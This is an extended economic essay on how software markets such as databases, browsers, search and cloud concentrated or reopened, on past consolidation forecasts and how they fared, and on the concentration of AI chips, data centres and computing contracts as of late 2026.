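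Switching costs explain much of how software vendors stayed dominant. A company writes its own programs around the database it buys and would have to rewrite and retest them to move to another, so a vendor can keep a customer for decades with a merely adequate product.

But a new application has no existing code to rewrite. In the late 2000s, web companies had more data than one large machine could handle, and many didn't need everything a relational database did. Google and Amazon had published descriptions of their internal systems, and programmers wrote similar free databases, such as Cassandra and MongoDB. *The Return of the Pendulum*, a 2024 essay from the software analyst firm RedMonk, describes how a single database category with a few vendors became half a dozen or more categories, each with at least four vendors that mattered. The old leaders kept most of their existing customers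 but lost much of the new business.

RedMonk thinks the database market began consolidating again around 2022. Relational databases learned to handle the loosely structured data the newcomers had specialised in, the newcomers added general-purpose features, and customers grew tired of managing many suppliers. It expects AI models to consolidate too, once customers tire of choosing between them. But the essay gives no market shares, and products can become more alike without the number of sellers falling. RedMonk's main evidence that such swings are inevitable is that they have happened before.

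### Web browsers

Tellis and colleagues count three leading browsers from 1994 to 1999: Mosaic, Netscape and Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Microsoft gave Explorer away and installed it with Windows. By the early 2000s it had about 95 percent of use, the closest to a complete monopoly in any of these histories.

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who heard the US government's antitrust case, concluded that Microsoft set out to cut Netscape's browser share in order to protect Windows. If programs could run inside a browser, it would matter less which operating system a computer had. An appeals court upheld the central finding in 2001 but threw out Jackson's order to break up the company. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied, according to the Independent Institute, which published their book, that no program of this kind had ever become a platform for mainstream software. That was a fair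 point at the time, but it no longer holds, since people now write documents and read email in browsers.

Microsoft lost the browser market after it stopped improving Internet Explorer, releasing version 6 in 2001 and the next version only in 2006. Firefox appeared in 2004, based on code that Netscape, which had lost to Microsoft, made public in 1998. Google followed with Chrome in 2008, using a page-drawing engine that Apple had developed from an existing free one. Chrome passed Explorer in 2012, according to the measurement firm StatCounter, and by 2025 it had roughly two thirds of the world's browsing.

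Three things made re-entry possible. Users could switch in a few minutes without losing anything, because websites are written to shared standards. Newcomers could build on free code. And Google could advertise Chrome on the most visited page on the web and install it on Android phones. A small company with an equally good browser would probably have done much worse.

Dozens of browsers now exist, but only three organisations (Google, Apple and Mozilla) maintain a widely used engine. Microsoft gave up its own engine and in 2020 rebuilt its browser, Edge, on Chromium, the free code behind Chrome. Opera, Brave and several others also use Chromium. AI has a similar gap between the organisations that can run a downloaded model and those that can train the next one.

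### Web search

Search had several leaders in the 1990s before Google pulled ahead. In his August 2024 ruling in the US government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google handled 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and almost 90 percent in 2020. Microsoft's Bing had about 6 percent. Mehta accepted that Google had built the best search engine, but found that it had broken the law to keep its monopoly.

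The violation concerned Google's payments to Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine, the one a device uses unless the owner changes the setting. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times everything else Google spent specifically on search. About half of American searches came through these paid defaults, and another fifth came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves.

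The key question is how much defaults matter, since users can change one in less than a minute. Bing had about 80 percent of searches on Edge, where it is the default, but only 6 percent overall. Some of that gap must come from Edge users who like Microsoft's products anyway. Defaults also don't always hold. Mozilla made Yahoo the American default in Firefox in 2014, many users changed it back, and Mozilla returned to Google in 2017. Defaults seem to be powerful when the default product is nearly as good as its rival and weaker when it is clearly worse.

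Google's size also improved its product. It received nine times as many queries as all its rivals together, and each query, with the link the user then clicked, helped it rank results. The contracts therefore brought in advertising revenue and also denied rivals the data they needed to catch up. Microsoft did not close the gap, although one of its executives testified that it had put about $100 billion into Bing over twenty years.

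In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying to be the default search engine. He banned exclusive contracts, including any for Gemini, and required Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He said generative AI had changed the case, because AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades, with the possible exception of Microsoft. If he is right, the threat to Google came from a new kind of product, as it had in databases, rather than from a better search engine.

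### Cloud infrastructure

Cloud infrastructure companies rent out computing power, storage and related services from their own data centres. This market is the closest of the five to AI because serving each customer takes physical equipment. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports worldwide shares calculated by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm.

| Company | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
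|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Top three | 62% | 61% |

The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 percent of the British and European market for basic cloud services, such as processing and storage, in 2024, and that Google had between 5 and 10 percent. The low ends of those ranges imply a Herfindahl index of at least 1,825, just above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Synergy's worldwide shares, which cover a wider set of services, give an index of only about 1,350.

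The CMA's explanation is mostly about capital. A provider has to build data centres and networks and fill them with servers, and it can't recover most of the cost if it leaves the market. Larger providers also have lower average costs and offer a wider range of services, which customers care about. Amazon spent $83 billion on property and equipment, including warehouses, in 2024. The CMA also found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and expected their positions to last.

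A few firms have kept most of the cloud market as it has grown. Mission Critical Magazine's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases* reported Synergy's figures for a quarter around 2015, when Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google together had well over half the market. IBM now has about 1 percent, and the other three together have 61 percent. Revenue in the latest quarter was $168 billion, about 28 times as much. If a provider's fixed cost had stayed the same, the simple entry model would allow about five times as many firms, since √28 is 5.3. Instead, the largest firms raised their spending as the market grew, and three of them still hold most of it. This is roughly what Sutton's theory predicts, and it is the best support for the theory in these histories.

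The CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider in a year. Switching is difficult because services differ between providers, staff know only one provider's services, and providers charged fees for moving data out. Stanciuc reports that Amazon and Microsoft have since dropped the fees for customers who switch and linked their data centres directly to Google's. These are voluntary commitments that the CMA accepted in March 2026 instead of opening a formal investigation.

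Google could gain three points of share in a year, even if no customers left Amazon, because the market grew by 55 percent. About 35 percent of the latest quarter's spending was new since a year earlier. Based on Synergy's market shares, Google and Amazon each took about a fifth of that new spending, although Amazon had started out more than twice as large.

New firms also entered. SpaceX, which bought xAI, has 3 percent, while Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, have 2 percent each. High capital costs are less of a barrier when investors are willing to cover them, and investors are currently very keen to fund businesses that serve AI. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that some consolidation will follow.

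### Five conditions under which a market closed

Taken together, these histories point to five conditions that helped to keep newcomers out.

1. Quality costs that rise with the market. The leaders spend more as sales grow, so a larger market has no more room for competitors.
2. Control of a needed input or channel. One firm owns or pays for something that its rivals need, such as an operating system or a default setting.
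3. Products that are hard to copy. A rival can't rebuild the product from free code, published ideas or inspection.
4. Customers who cannot easily switch. Changing supplier means rewriting programs, moving data or retraining staff.
5. Leads that compound. Being ahead this year makes it easier to be ahead next year, as Google's query data did.

| Market | Rising quality costs | Input or channel | Hard to copy | Hard to switch | Compounding lead | Result |
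|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software to 1993 | No | No | No | Partly | No | Leaders replaced |
| Office software since 1993 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Microsoft, then Google as a second supplier |
| Databases | No | No | No | Yes | No | Closed for old applications, open for new ones |
| Browsers under Explorer | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Closed for several years, then reopened |
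| Search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | One leader since at least 2009 |
| Cloud | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Three leaders, with shares still moving |

Some of these entries are debatable. Office software before 1993 counts as easy to copy because other firms sold cheap clones of 1-2-3, but Lotus sued several of them and won some of the cases. Spreadsheet users also had their own macros, small programs that might not work in another spreadsheet program, so the entry for switching is "partly".

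No single condition kept a market fully closed. Control of distribution gave Microsoft the browser market for less than a decade, and switching costs protected database companies only where customers already had applications running on their products. Search fully met four conditions and has been the hardest market to enter. Markets that reopened usually did so after new uses or a new platform appeared, which let newcomers win customers who weren't tied to an existing supplier.

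Five cases can't prove that the conditions caused these outcomes. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers six. The conditions also come from markets whose outcomes were already known, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. Some conditions are also partly results of dominance. For example, Google could afford $26.3 billion for defaults because it already led in search.

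A list of famous cases also leaves out categories such as business applications and marketing software, where many firms survived, because people write histories of markets that somebody won. Conclusions also depend on when a market is observed. In 2003, Microsoft had almost all browser use and most office software revenue, and three or four firms had the database market. An observer could reasonably have called all three markets closed, but would have been right only about office software.

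## Forecasts of consolidation and what happened to them

Larry Ellison, who ran the database company Oracle, was among those who thought in 2003 that the software industry was consolidating. He had already forecast this for business applications, the programs companies use for accounts, payroll, orders and customer records. "Only Oracle and SAP will remain," he told Oracle's customers in the summer of 2001, according to Information Age's *Feeding frenzy*. SAP, a German company, was the market leader. In April 2003 he extended the forecast to the whole technology industry, saying that a few big names would survive and that there were "at least 1,000 Silicon Valley companies that need to go bankrupt" (Information Age, 2003).

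Executives, investors and advisers have since made many similar forecasts, including some recent ones about AI. The accuracy of the earlier forecasts is a rough guide to how much weight the current ones deserve.

### Ellison's two survivors

Ellison argued that too many companies sold a single product or served a tiny niche, and that prices were falling as products became interchangeable. He did not say when consolidation would happen. He also had an obvious interest in it, because Oracle competed with many of these companies and was about to bid for one of the largest. Taschek, the *eWeek* columnist, wrote that only Oracle would benefit from having fewer vendors.

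The takeovers came quickly. Information Age counted about 50 major vendors of business applications at the time of the 2001 forecast, and by about the start of 2004 only 19 were left. Microsoft had bought Great Plains for $1.1 billion and Navision for $1.3 billion. PeopleSoft, an American maker of personnel and accounting software, bought its rival JD Edwards for $1.7 billion in June 2003. Oracle launched a hostile bid for PeopleSoft the same month and completed the purchase in January 2005.

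The survivors also differed greatly in size. Based on the revenues listed in Information Age, SAP, PeopleSoft and Oracle had 72 percent of the $17.2 billion total for all 19. Helmut Taeger, who managed computing at the German railway Die Bahn, told the magazine that only those three could serve an organisation of its size, and that a merger would leave two. For the core systems of very large companies, the 2001 forecast was close to right.

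Ellison was also good at predicting which companies would survive. According to a summary of his *Wall Street Journal* interview relayed in *ACM Technews article* (Jenkin, 2003), he listed nine winners and four likely casualties. All four casualties lost their independence. Commerce One went bankrupt in 2004, Oracle itself bought Siebel Systems in 2006 and BEA Systems in 2008, and SAP bought Ariba in 2012. All of the winners except Yahoo were still large independent companies twenty years later.

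He was wrong about who would come next. The summary's list of winners left out both Google and Salesforce, then a young company that rented out customer-management software over the internet. Under this model, called software as a service (SaaS), the customer pays a subscription and the vendor runs the program on its own machines. By 2023 Salesforce was level with SAP at the top of the business applications market, according to *Worldwide Enterprise Applications Revenue Grew 12.0% in 2023* (2024), from the market research firm IDC. The five largest vendors had 21.2 percent of the market's $356 billion in revenue. That share is not directly comparable with Information Age's 72 percent, because IDC includes engineering and factory software, which Information Age left out. But IDC tracked more than 400 vendors, which is far from the forecast of two survivors.

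PeopleSoft's founder, David Duffield, co-founded one of the new companies, Workday, after he lost the fight against Oracle's takeover. Workday sells personnel and accounting software online. It was among the ten largest vendors in 2022, according to IDC figures that FutureCIO reported. Together, those ten had 30.8 percent of revenue, slightly less than in 2021.

### Two vendors with 80 percent

Mark Hurd, one of Oracle's two chief executives, made a more precise forecast in October 2015. He told the company's annual conference that two suppliers of software suites would own 80 percent of the SaaS market by 2025 (Constellation Research, *Oracle CEO Mark Hurd's OpenWorld Keynote*, 2015). One of the two would be Oracle, according to The Register (2015). Hurd later raised the figure to about 90 percent and still declined to name the other company (ChannelE2E, *Oracle CEO*).

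Programs in one suite can share a schema, the definition of how data is laid out, so an order entered in the sales program appears in the accounts without anyone writing a connection. Hurd expected this saving to push customers towards suites, according to DBTA's *Oracle CEO Mark Hurd Outlines Top Predictions for Next 10 Years* (2015). ITWeb called the forecast "a huge leap of faith" but agreed that combining products from many vendors worked badly at scale, and that large firms kept returning to suites for that reason. Kugel, in *Oracle Must Pivot to Business Applications*, thought the forecast highly improbable.

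Kugel was right. Two years into the forecast period, Microsoft had a little over 15 percent of the market for business subscription software, Salesforce a little over 10 percent, and Oracle between 5 and 10 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Fortune (2017). In customer management software, one of the largest categories, Salesforce had 20.0 percent of the market in 2025, Oracle 4.1 percent and Microsoft 4.0 percent (CX Foundation, 2026).

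The forecast also fails under a different definition of the market. The five largest vendors had 21.2 percent of all business application revenue in 2023. Even if cloud products were only half of that market and those vendors earned all their revenue from the cloud, the five together would have had about 42 percent of the cloud market, roughly half the share Hurd expected two companies to have.

### Marketing software

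People who follow marketing software, such as tools for sending email campaigns, managing websites and tracking customers, have a long record of failed consolidation forecasts. Scott Brinker, who writes the blog chiefmartec, has counted these products almost every year since 2011.

| 2011 | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 947 | 1,876 | 5,381 | 6,829 | 11,038 | 14,106 | 15,384 | 15,505 |

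*MarketTech 2.0*, by Catapult Advisors, a firm that advises on company sales, predicted that marketing technology would continue to consolidate in 2013, citing Oracle's purchase of the marketing company Eloqua. Brinker expected the number of vendors to level off in 2016, as TrustRadius' *Number of Martech vendors to plateau in 2016?* reported, but the 2017 count was almost three times that of 2015. In chiefmartec's *The myth of martech consolidation is dead. Now what?* (2018), Brinker noted that the people who used to insist on consolidation had stopped arguing for it. *Marketing Prediction #2* (Colby, March 2020) still forecast that growth would "screech to a halt", because it had slowed to 240 products in the previous year. By 2023 there were over 11,000 products.

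Brinker's counts need some caution. He finds products partly through software directories, so some of the growth comes from better searching. He warned in chiefmartec's *Marketing Technology Landscape Supergraphic (2017)* that the list was surely full of errors and omissions. He also worked for years at HubSpot, a marketing software company, where his job was to encourage other firms to build products that connect to HubSpot's. Still, products missed in earlier counts can't plausibly account for a hundredfold increase.

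His most useful exercise was to follow one group of companies over time. Chiefmartec's *The 2010 marketing technology proto-landscape did consolidate by 61%* (2017) checked on 142 companies he had put on a slide in 2010 and found that 87 of them, or 61 percent, had closed or been sold. The people who predicted takeovers were right about them, but American government statistics show that about 62.5 percent of all new businesses disappear within nine years, so marketing software companies had disappeared at about the same rate as new businesses in general.

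Ellison's forecast of a thousand bankruptcies also looks much less dramatic when compared with the average rate at which companies close or are sold. Taschek put the number of high-tech companies in Silicon Valley at about 10,000, so Ellison was talking about a tenth of them. Losing 62.5 percent of companies in nine years works out at about 10 percent a year. If technology companies close or sell at that average rate, about a thousand would disappear in an ordinary year, although few would go bankrupt. The applications market shrank much faster after 2001, losing 31 of about 50 vendors in under three years.

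In 2026 the number of marketing technology products nearly stopped growing. chiefmartec's *2026 Marketing Technology Landscape Supergraphic* (2026) reports 1,488 additions and 1,367 removals, an increase of 0.79 percent, and raises the possibility that the field has peaked. Half of the removed products dated from the 2010s, and most of the companies behind the removed products had 50 or fewer staff. The plateau that forecasters predicted may be arriving about a decade late, at a hundred times the 2011 level.

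### Five computers

Thomas Watson, head of IBM, supposedly said in the 1940s that the world had a market for about five computers. In late 2006 Greg Papadopoulos, chief technology officer of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, revived the line as a serious forecast that "the world needs only five computers" (quoted in Dawn). By "computer" he meant a worldwide network of data centres that sells computing over the internet. *Only five computers?* (Dempsey, 2007) quotes a longer version, in which he predicted more or less five global giants, with a few dozen national or regional companies and some specialists behind them, much like the energy business.

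Papadopoulos thought the giants would buy their equipment from a few expert suppliers, as airlines and power companies do. Sun hoped to be one of those suppliers.

This forecast has proved more accurate than Oracle's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 61 percent of cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and many smaller providers shared the rest. All three were among the six candidates Papadopoulos mentioned, though he declined to bet on any of them. His other guesses were less accurate. He expected at least one of the five, perhaps the largest, to be Chinese, but no Chinese company is in the top three. He also thought the giants would absorb nearly all the other online services, including those that sell applications. Hurd made the same mistake nine years later. Sun did not get to supply the giants, because Oracle bought it in 2010.

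### What people forecast for AI in 2023

In a pitch for funding in the spring of 2023, Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It wanted up to $5 billion over two years, and planned to spend $1 billion of it within 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. TechCrunch obtained the pitch, and Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* carries an extract.

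This forecast can't strictly be judged yet, because the "subsequent cycles" begin with the models of 2027. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly points the other way. Google climbed into the top three only this autumn, and Moonshot is a few months behind. Anthropic's own history also fits the claim poorly. OpenAI had the early lead, but by May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was describing it as playing catch-up to Anthropic.

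Some evidence points the other way. Fortune (2026) reported on a draft announcement, leaked in March 2026, in which Anthropic described a new model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". This is one company's description of its own product in one field, but Anthropic kept the model from general release for months, and public rankings can miss a lead of that kind. As of December 2026, no company appears to have pulled out of reach, though the pitch could still prove right if the gap starts to widen. A company raising money also has an obvious incentive to tell investors that latecomers will soon be unable to catch up.

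A similar idea circulated at Microsoft, where executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that when the industry moves to a new technology, whoever launches first wins in the long run, "just because they got started first" (quoted by VentureBeat). OpenAI was first with a popular chatbot and is still one of the two clearest leaders, but it is no longer in front.

The best-known of the three remarks came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in New Delhi in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist and former head of Google in India, asked him how an Indian start-up might build something substantial in foundation models (large general-purpose models). Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", according to DailyAI, but added that it was their job to try anyway.

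Whether Altman was wrong depends on the question he was answering. Outlook Business' *5 Major Shifts In AI Landscape Since Sam Altman's Last Visit* describes it as being about a small team with $10 million. If so, his remark has held up, since no team with that budget has reached the frontier. Altman defended it along those lines in February 2025, telling an Indian minister that people had perhaps taken it out of context and that staying at the frontier was still expensive (Storyboard18). DeepSeek had just become famous for a cheap training run, but the company's total budget was more than $10 million.

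Most people understood the claim more broadly, to mean that nobody new could compete with OpenAI. That was wrong within about two years, by which time many other laboratories had passed GPT-4. Anthropic has since passed OpenAI itself. In India, several start-ups, including Sarvam AI and Krutrim, are building foundation models with government support, according to Storyboard18, although none is close to the leaders.

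### The memo that forecast the opposite

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, thought the leaders were about to lose their advantage. Fortune (2023) reports that he circulated a memo inside the company in early April 2023. A month later, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, while making clear that they disagreed with it. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning something that protects a company from competitors, because volunteers working with public models were improving faster than either company. He wrote that open alternatives to OpenAI's models "can and will eventually eclipse them" unless the company changed course.

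He based this on a few weeks of remarkable progress by volunteers. The weights of LLaMA, Meta's language model, had leaked in March 2023, and volunteers had adapted it with a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Further training normally changes all of a model's weights. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and stores the change to each large table of weights separately, as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, the full change is about 17 million numbers, while two tables that are 8 numbers wide hold 65,536, or 256 times fewer. An adaptation therefore cost about $100 and took an evening on a good laptop, and people could combine several adaptations by stacking them.

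Sernau inferred that many cheap improvements to small models would beat occasional, very large training runs. He had some support from tests in which people comparing Koala, a volunteer model, with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

The inference had two weak points. Volunteers could adapt LLaMA only because a very rich company had trained it, so their progress depended on somebody continuing to pay for expensive training and give the models away. And people judging everyday chat answers can't easily see differences between models that are obvious on hard work. The leader's margin over open-weight models widened when Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests.

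Judged from December 2026, the memo does reasonably well on technology and badly on business. Anyone with enough hardware can download models far better than any that existed when Sernau wrote, though large companies, rather than individuals with laptops, built most of the strong ones. Sernau expected few customers to pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable, but OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, and investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Fortune (2026)). In a sense nobody has tested his claim about customers, because free models have not been comparable on the hardest tasks. He also named Meta as the one clear winner from open models, but Meta has so far not released the weights of its newest models.

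A more recent forecast has held so far, though it has not had long to be tested. In 2025 the investor Elad Gil wrote in *AI Market Clarity* that few new companies would join the core group of language-model developers, since the capital required had reached many billions of dollars. He named seven core companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. All three of December's working leaders are on that list, and no start-up founded since has joined them. The Chinese developers, which he set aside for another essay, have come closest. Gil invests in AI companies that buy from the developers, so he had less to gain than Altman did from discouraging rivals.

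### All the forecasts together

| Who and when | Forecast | Speaker's interest | Market | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison, 2001 | Only Oracle and SAP remain | Ran Oracle | Business applications | None | Wrong overall, nearly right for the largest customers |
| Ellison, 2003 | Few survivors, at least 1,000 bankruptcies | Ran Oracle, about to bid for a rival | Technology industry | None | Many takeovers, then new entrants |
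| Papadopoulos, 2006 | About five global giants | Sun hoped to supply them | Computing over the internet | None | Close for cloud infrastructure, wrong for applications |
| Catapult Advisors, for 2013 | More consolidation | Advises on company sales | Marketing software | 1 year | Takeovers went on, the product count soared |
| Hurd, 2015 | Two vendors with 80% | Oracle to be one of them | Cloud applications | 2025 | Wrong by a wide margin |
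| Brinker, for 2016 | Number of vendors levels off | Publishes the count, ran a trade conference | Marketing software | 1 year | Wrong, possibly right ten years late |
| Colby, 2020 | Growth will "screech to a halt" | Wrote for a marketing consultancy | Marketing software | None | Wrong for at least five years |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Leaders of 2025–26 will be out of reach | Raising up to $5 billion | Frontier models | From 2027 | Too early, with little sign of it so far |
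| Schillace, 2023 | The first company wins | Microsoft had backed OpenAI | AI products | Long term | OpenAI still a leader, no longer in front |
| Altman, 2023 | "Totally hopeless" to compete | Ran OpenAI | Foundation models | None | Right for tiny budgets, wrong for well-funded rivals |
| Sernau, 2023 | Open models will eclipse closed ones | Wanted Google to publish more | Language models | "Eventually" | Open models much better, closed ones still ahead and earning more |
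| Gil, 2025 | Few new core developers | Invests in AI start-ups | Language models | None | Right so far |

Eight of the twelve have no date or only "long term" or "eventually", so their authors could go on saying "not yet" indefinitely.

### Why so many failed

The most common error was to count the companies leaving a market and ignore those entering it. If B products enter a market each year and a fraction d of the existing ones leaves, the number of products settles at B/d, where entries equal exits. In Brinker's figures for marketing products, 2,489 entered in the year to 2025 and 1,211 of 14,106 left, or 8.6 percent. At those rates the count would eventually settle at about 29,000. The following year 1,488 entered and 8.9 percent left, which gives about 16,700. The exit rate, which is what takeover headlines report, hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference came from the fall in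 new entries.

In chiefmartec's *The paradox of simultaneous martech consolidation and expansion, illustrated* (2018), Brinker described the emails he received. Whenever a few marketing companies merged, readers wrote to say that consolidation had started, but for each company that left his list, about ten new ones asked to join.

New firms kept entering partly because the cloud made it cheap to start one. chiefmartec's *What if 1,000+ marketing technology vendors were the new normal?* calls marketing technology the first major business market of the cloud era. A start-up could rent servers by the hour, build on free code and connect its product to a large vendor's through a published interface. This also weakened Hurd's argument, because customers could get part of the benefit of a suite without buying everything from one company. In terms of the entry model, the fixed cost fell and total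 spending rose, and both changes leave room for more firms. Ellison drew his conclusions from an industry in which a vendor needed a sales force and installation consultants before it could sell anything, and Salesforce was already working around that requirement.

The number of firms in a market can grow greatly while most of the revenue stays with a few. Suppose ten companies earn 80 percent of a $100 billion market, and a thousand new ones then appear with sales of $1 million each. The newcomers add only about 1 percent to the market's revenue. Brinker concedes in *From @Chiefmartec* that, judged by revenue, one could argue that marketing software had already consolidated. So the forecasters could be right about revenue and the sceptics about the number of firms. Sernau mistook a flood of new models for a shift in who would earn the revenue.

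Hurd forecast market shares, so the revenue figures don't make his prediction any more accurate. They lend some support to Papadopoulos's forecast, which allowed for dozens of small companies alongside the giants.

### Are these just the memorable ones?

The record of failed consolidation forecasts is almost certainly biased to some extent, because people retell forecasts that were bold and wrong, and a forecast of two survivors is much easier to get wrong than one of "some more mergers". The extreme case is Watson's supposed forecast of a world market for five computers. It may be the most repeated bad forecast in computing, and there is no good evidence that he made it. Brinker collected failed headlines to make fun of them, so they are not a fair sample.

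It is fairer to judge all the forecasts that one source reported at one time. In *Shrink Rap*, Cone (2004) gathered several views of the software industry in December 2004. Ellison thought Silicon Valley would come to resemble Detroit, and called needing so many software companies "a very bizarre idea". Brendan Barnicle, a financial analyst, expected more consolidation, especially by Oracle and Microsoft. Jamie Lewis, who ran a research firm, thought that older categories such as accounting and customer management would mature while start-ups kept opening new ones, such as software that controls who can log in to what. Barnicle and Lewis were both about right, but hardly anyone quotes them.

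Gartner's 2003 forecast has also been forgotten. Information Age reported Gartner's suggestion that half of the computer vendors of 2002 would close or be sold by the end of 2004. The business applications market had already lost more than half of its vendors, so the forecast came true in that segment, even though it sounds as extreme as Ellison's. But this was only one segment, and probably the most active one for takeovers.

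Forecasters have also erred in both directions, predicting too little concentration as well as too much. In the same week that he predicted a thousand bankruptcies, Ellison said that "all hell will break loose" for Microsoft once the free operating system Linux had a good enough office suite, but Microsoft still dominates office software. Jay McBain, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, guessed in 2017 that the world might have a million software companies by 2027, up from about 100,000 (chiefmartec's *1 million software companies by 2027?*). His guess can be checked next year.

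The table is decent evidence that people underestimate how many firms will survive in ordinary software, and weaker evidence about AI. Apart from the cautious forecasts, the best were Papadopoulos's on cloud infrastructure and, so far, Gil's on language models, both about businesses that take billions of dollars to enter. A marketing start-up can rent everything it needs with a credit card, but a company training a frontier model needs chips, somewhere to put them, and an investor or parent company willing to pay for both.

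## Who controls the chips, data centres and money

Fewer companies compete at several steps in the supply chain for frontier models than in developing the models themselves. Any of these suppliers could in principle influence who can train the next model, but so far they have sold to almost every developer that could pay, including their own competitors.

### Chips

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100 equivalents, a chip's peak calculations per second divided by those of Nvidia's H100. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 65.5 percent of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google, which designs its own chips (called TPUs), had about 22 percent, AMD and Amazon about 5 percent each, and the Chinese company Huawei 3 percent. Real performance depends on the task, so small differences between these shares mean little, but Nvidia's lead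 is large. The shares give a Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, of about 4,800, roughly that of a market split equally between two firms.

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so customers paid about four times what the products cost Nvidia to supply. This markup gives Google and Amazon a strong reason to design their own chips. Start-ups that rent Nvidia chips pay it through their cloud bills.

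Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design chips but leave most of the manufacturing to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, an undated essay by the blogger tmychow from around the time of GPT-4.5, puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at about 67 percent. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make one advanced generation of chips. By 2020, only three could make the 7-nanometre generation, and tmychow thinks TSMC is now alone at the frontier. A cutting-edge factory costs $20 billion or more. The number of leading manufacturers fell even as demand for chips grew enormously, which fits Sutton's account of firms that keep raising their spending.

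tmychow expects AI developers to go the same way. But a chipmaker that falls behind cannot rent a better factory for a few months, whereas an AI developer can rent better computers.

Nvidia also reserves supplies well in advance. Its commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is more than three times Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, and rival chip designers have to compete for the remaining capacity.

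### Data centres and rented computing

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad.

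Using chips is different from owning them. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
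| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres also grew, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models and the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. Newcomers can compete for some of that capacity, but the amount may shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined 20 percent of the total and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent in five. After that, they could grow only as fast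 as chip production.

Signed contracts are also concentrated in a few firms. OpenAI's are worth $730.4 billion and Anthropic's $671.5 billion, together 89 percent of the total in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). These face values include optional amounts, so actual spending could be much lower. Among suppliers, Oracle and Microsoft each hold about $300 billion in contracts, and Amazon has $248 billion from the two developers.

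### How a supplier can shut developers out

Suppliers have the most power when chips are scarce. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes tight supplies of graphics processors and memory in November. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, is shipping to cloud companies including CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A developer without a contract for such machines has to train on older ones or wait.

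Cloud companies can also exchange computing for shares. For example, a cloud company might buy a $1 billion stake in a start-up with credits that work only in its own data centres, and supplying that computing might cost it $600 million. The start-up gets computing it could not have afforded, while the cloud company gets discounted shares and a customer whose engineers build around its systems.

The cloud companies also sell developers' models to their own customers and keep part of the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales and also pays the cloud companies a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of the revenue from these sales as its own but did not pay for the computing.

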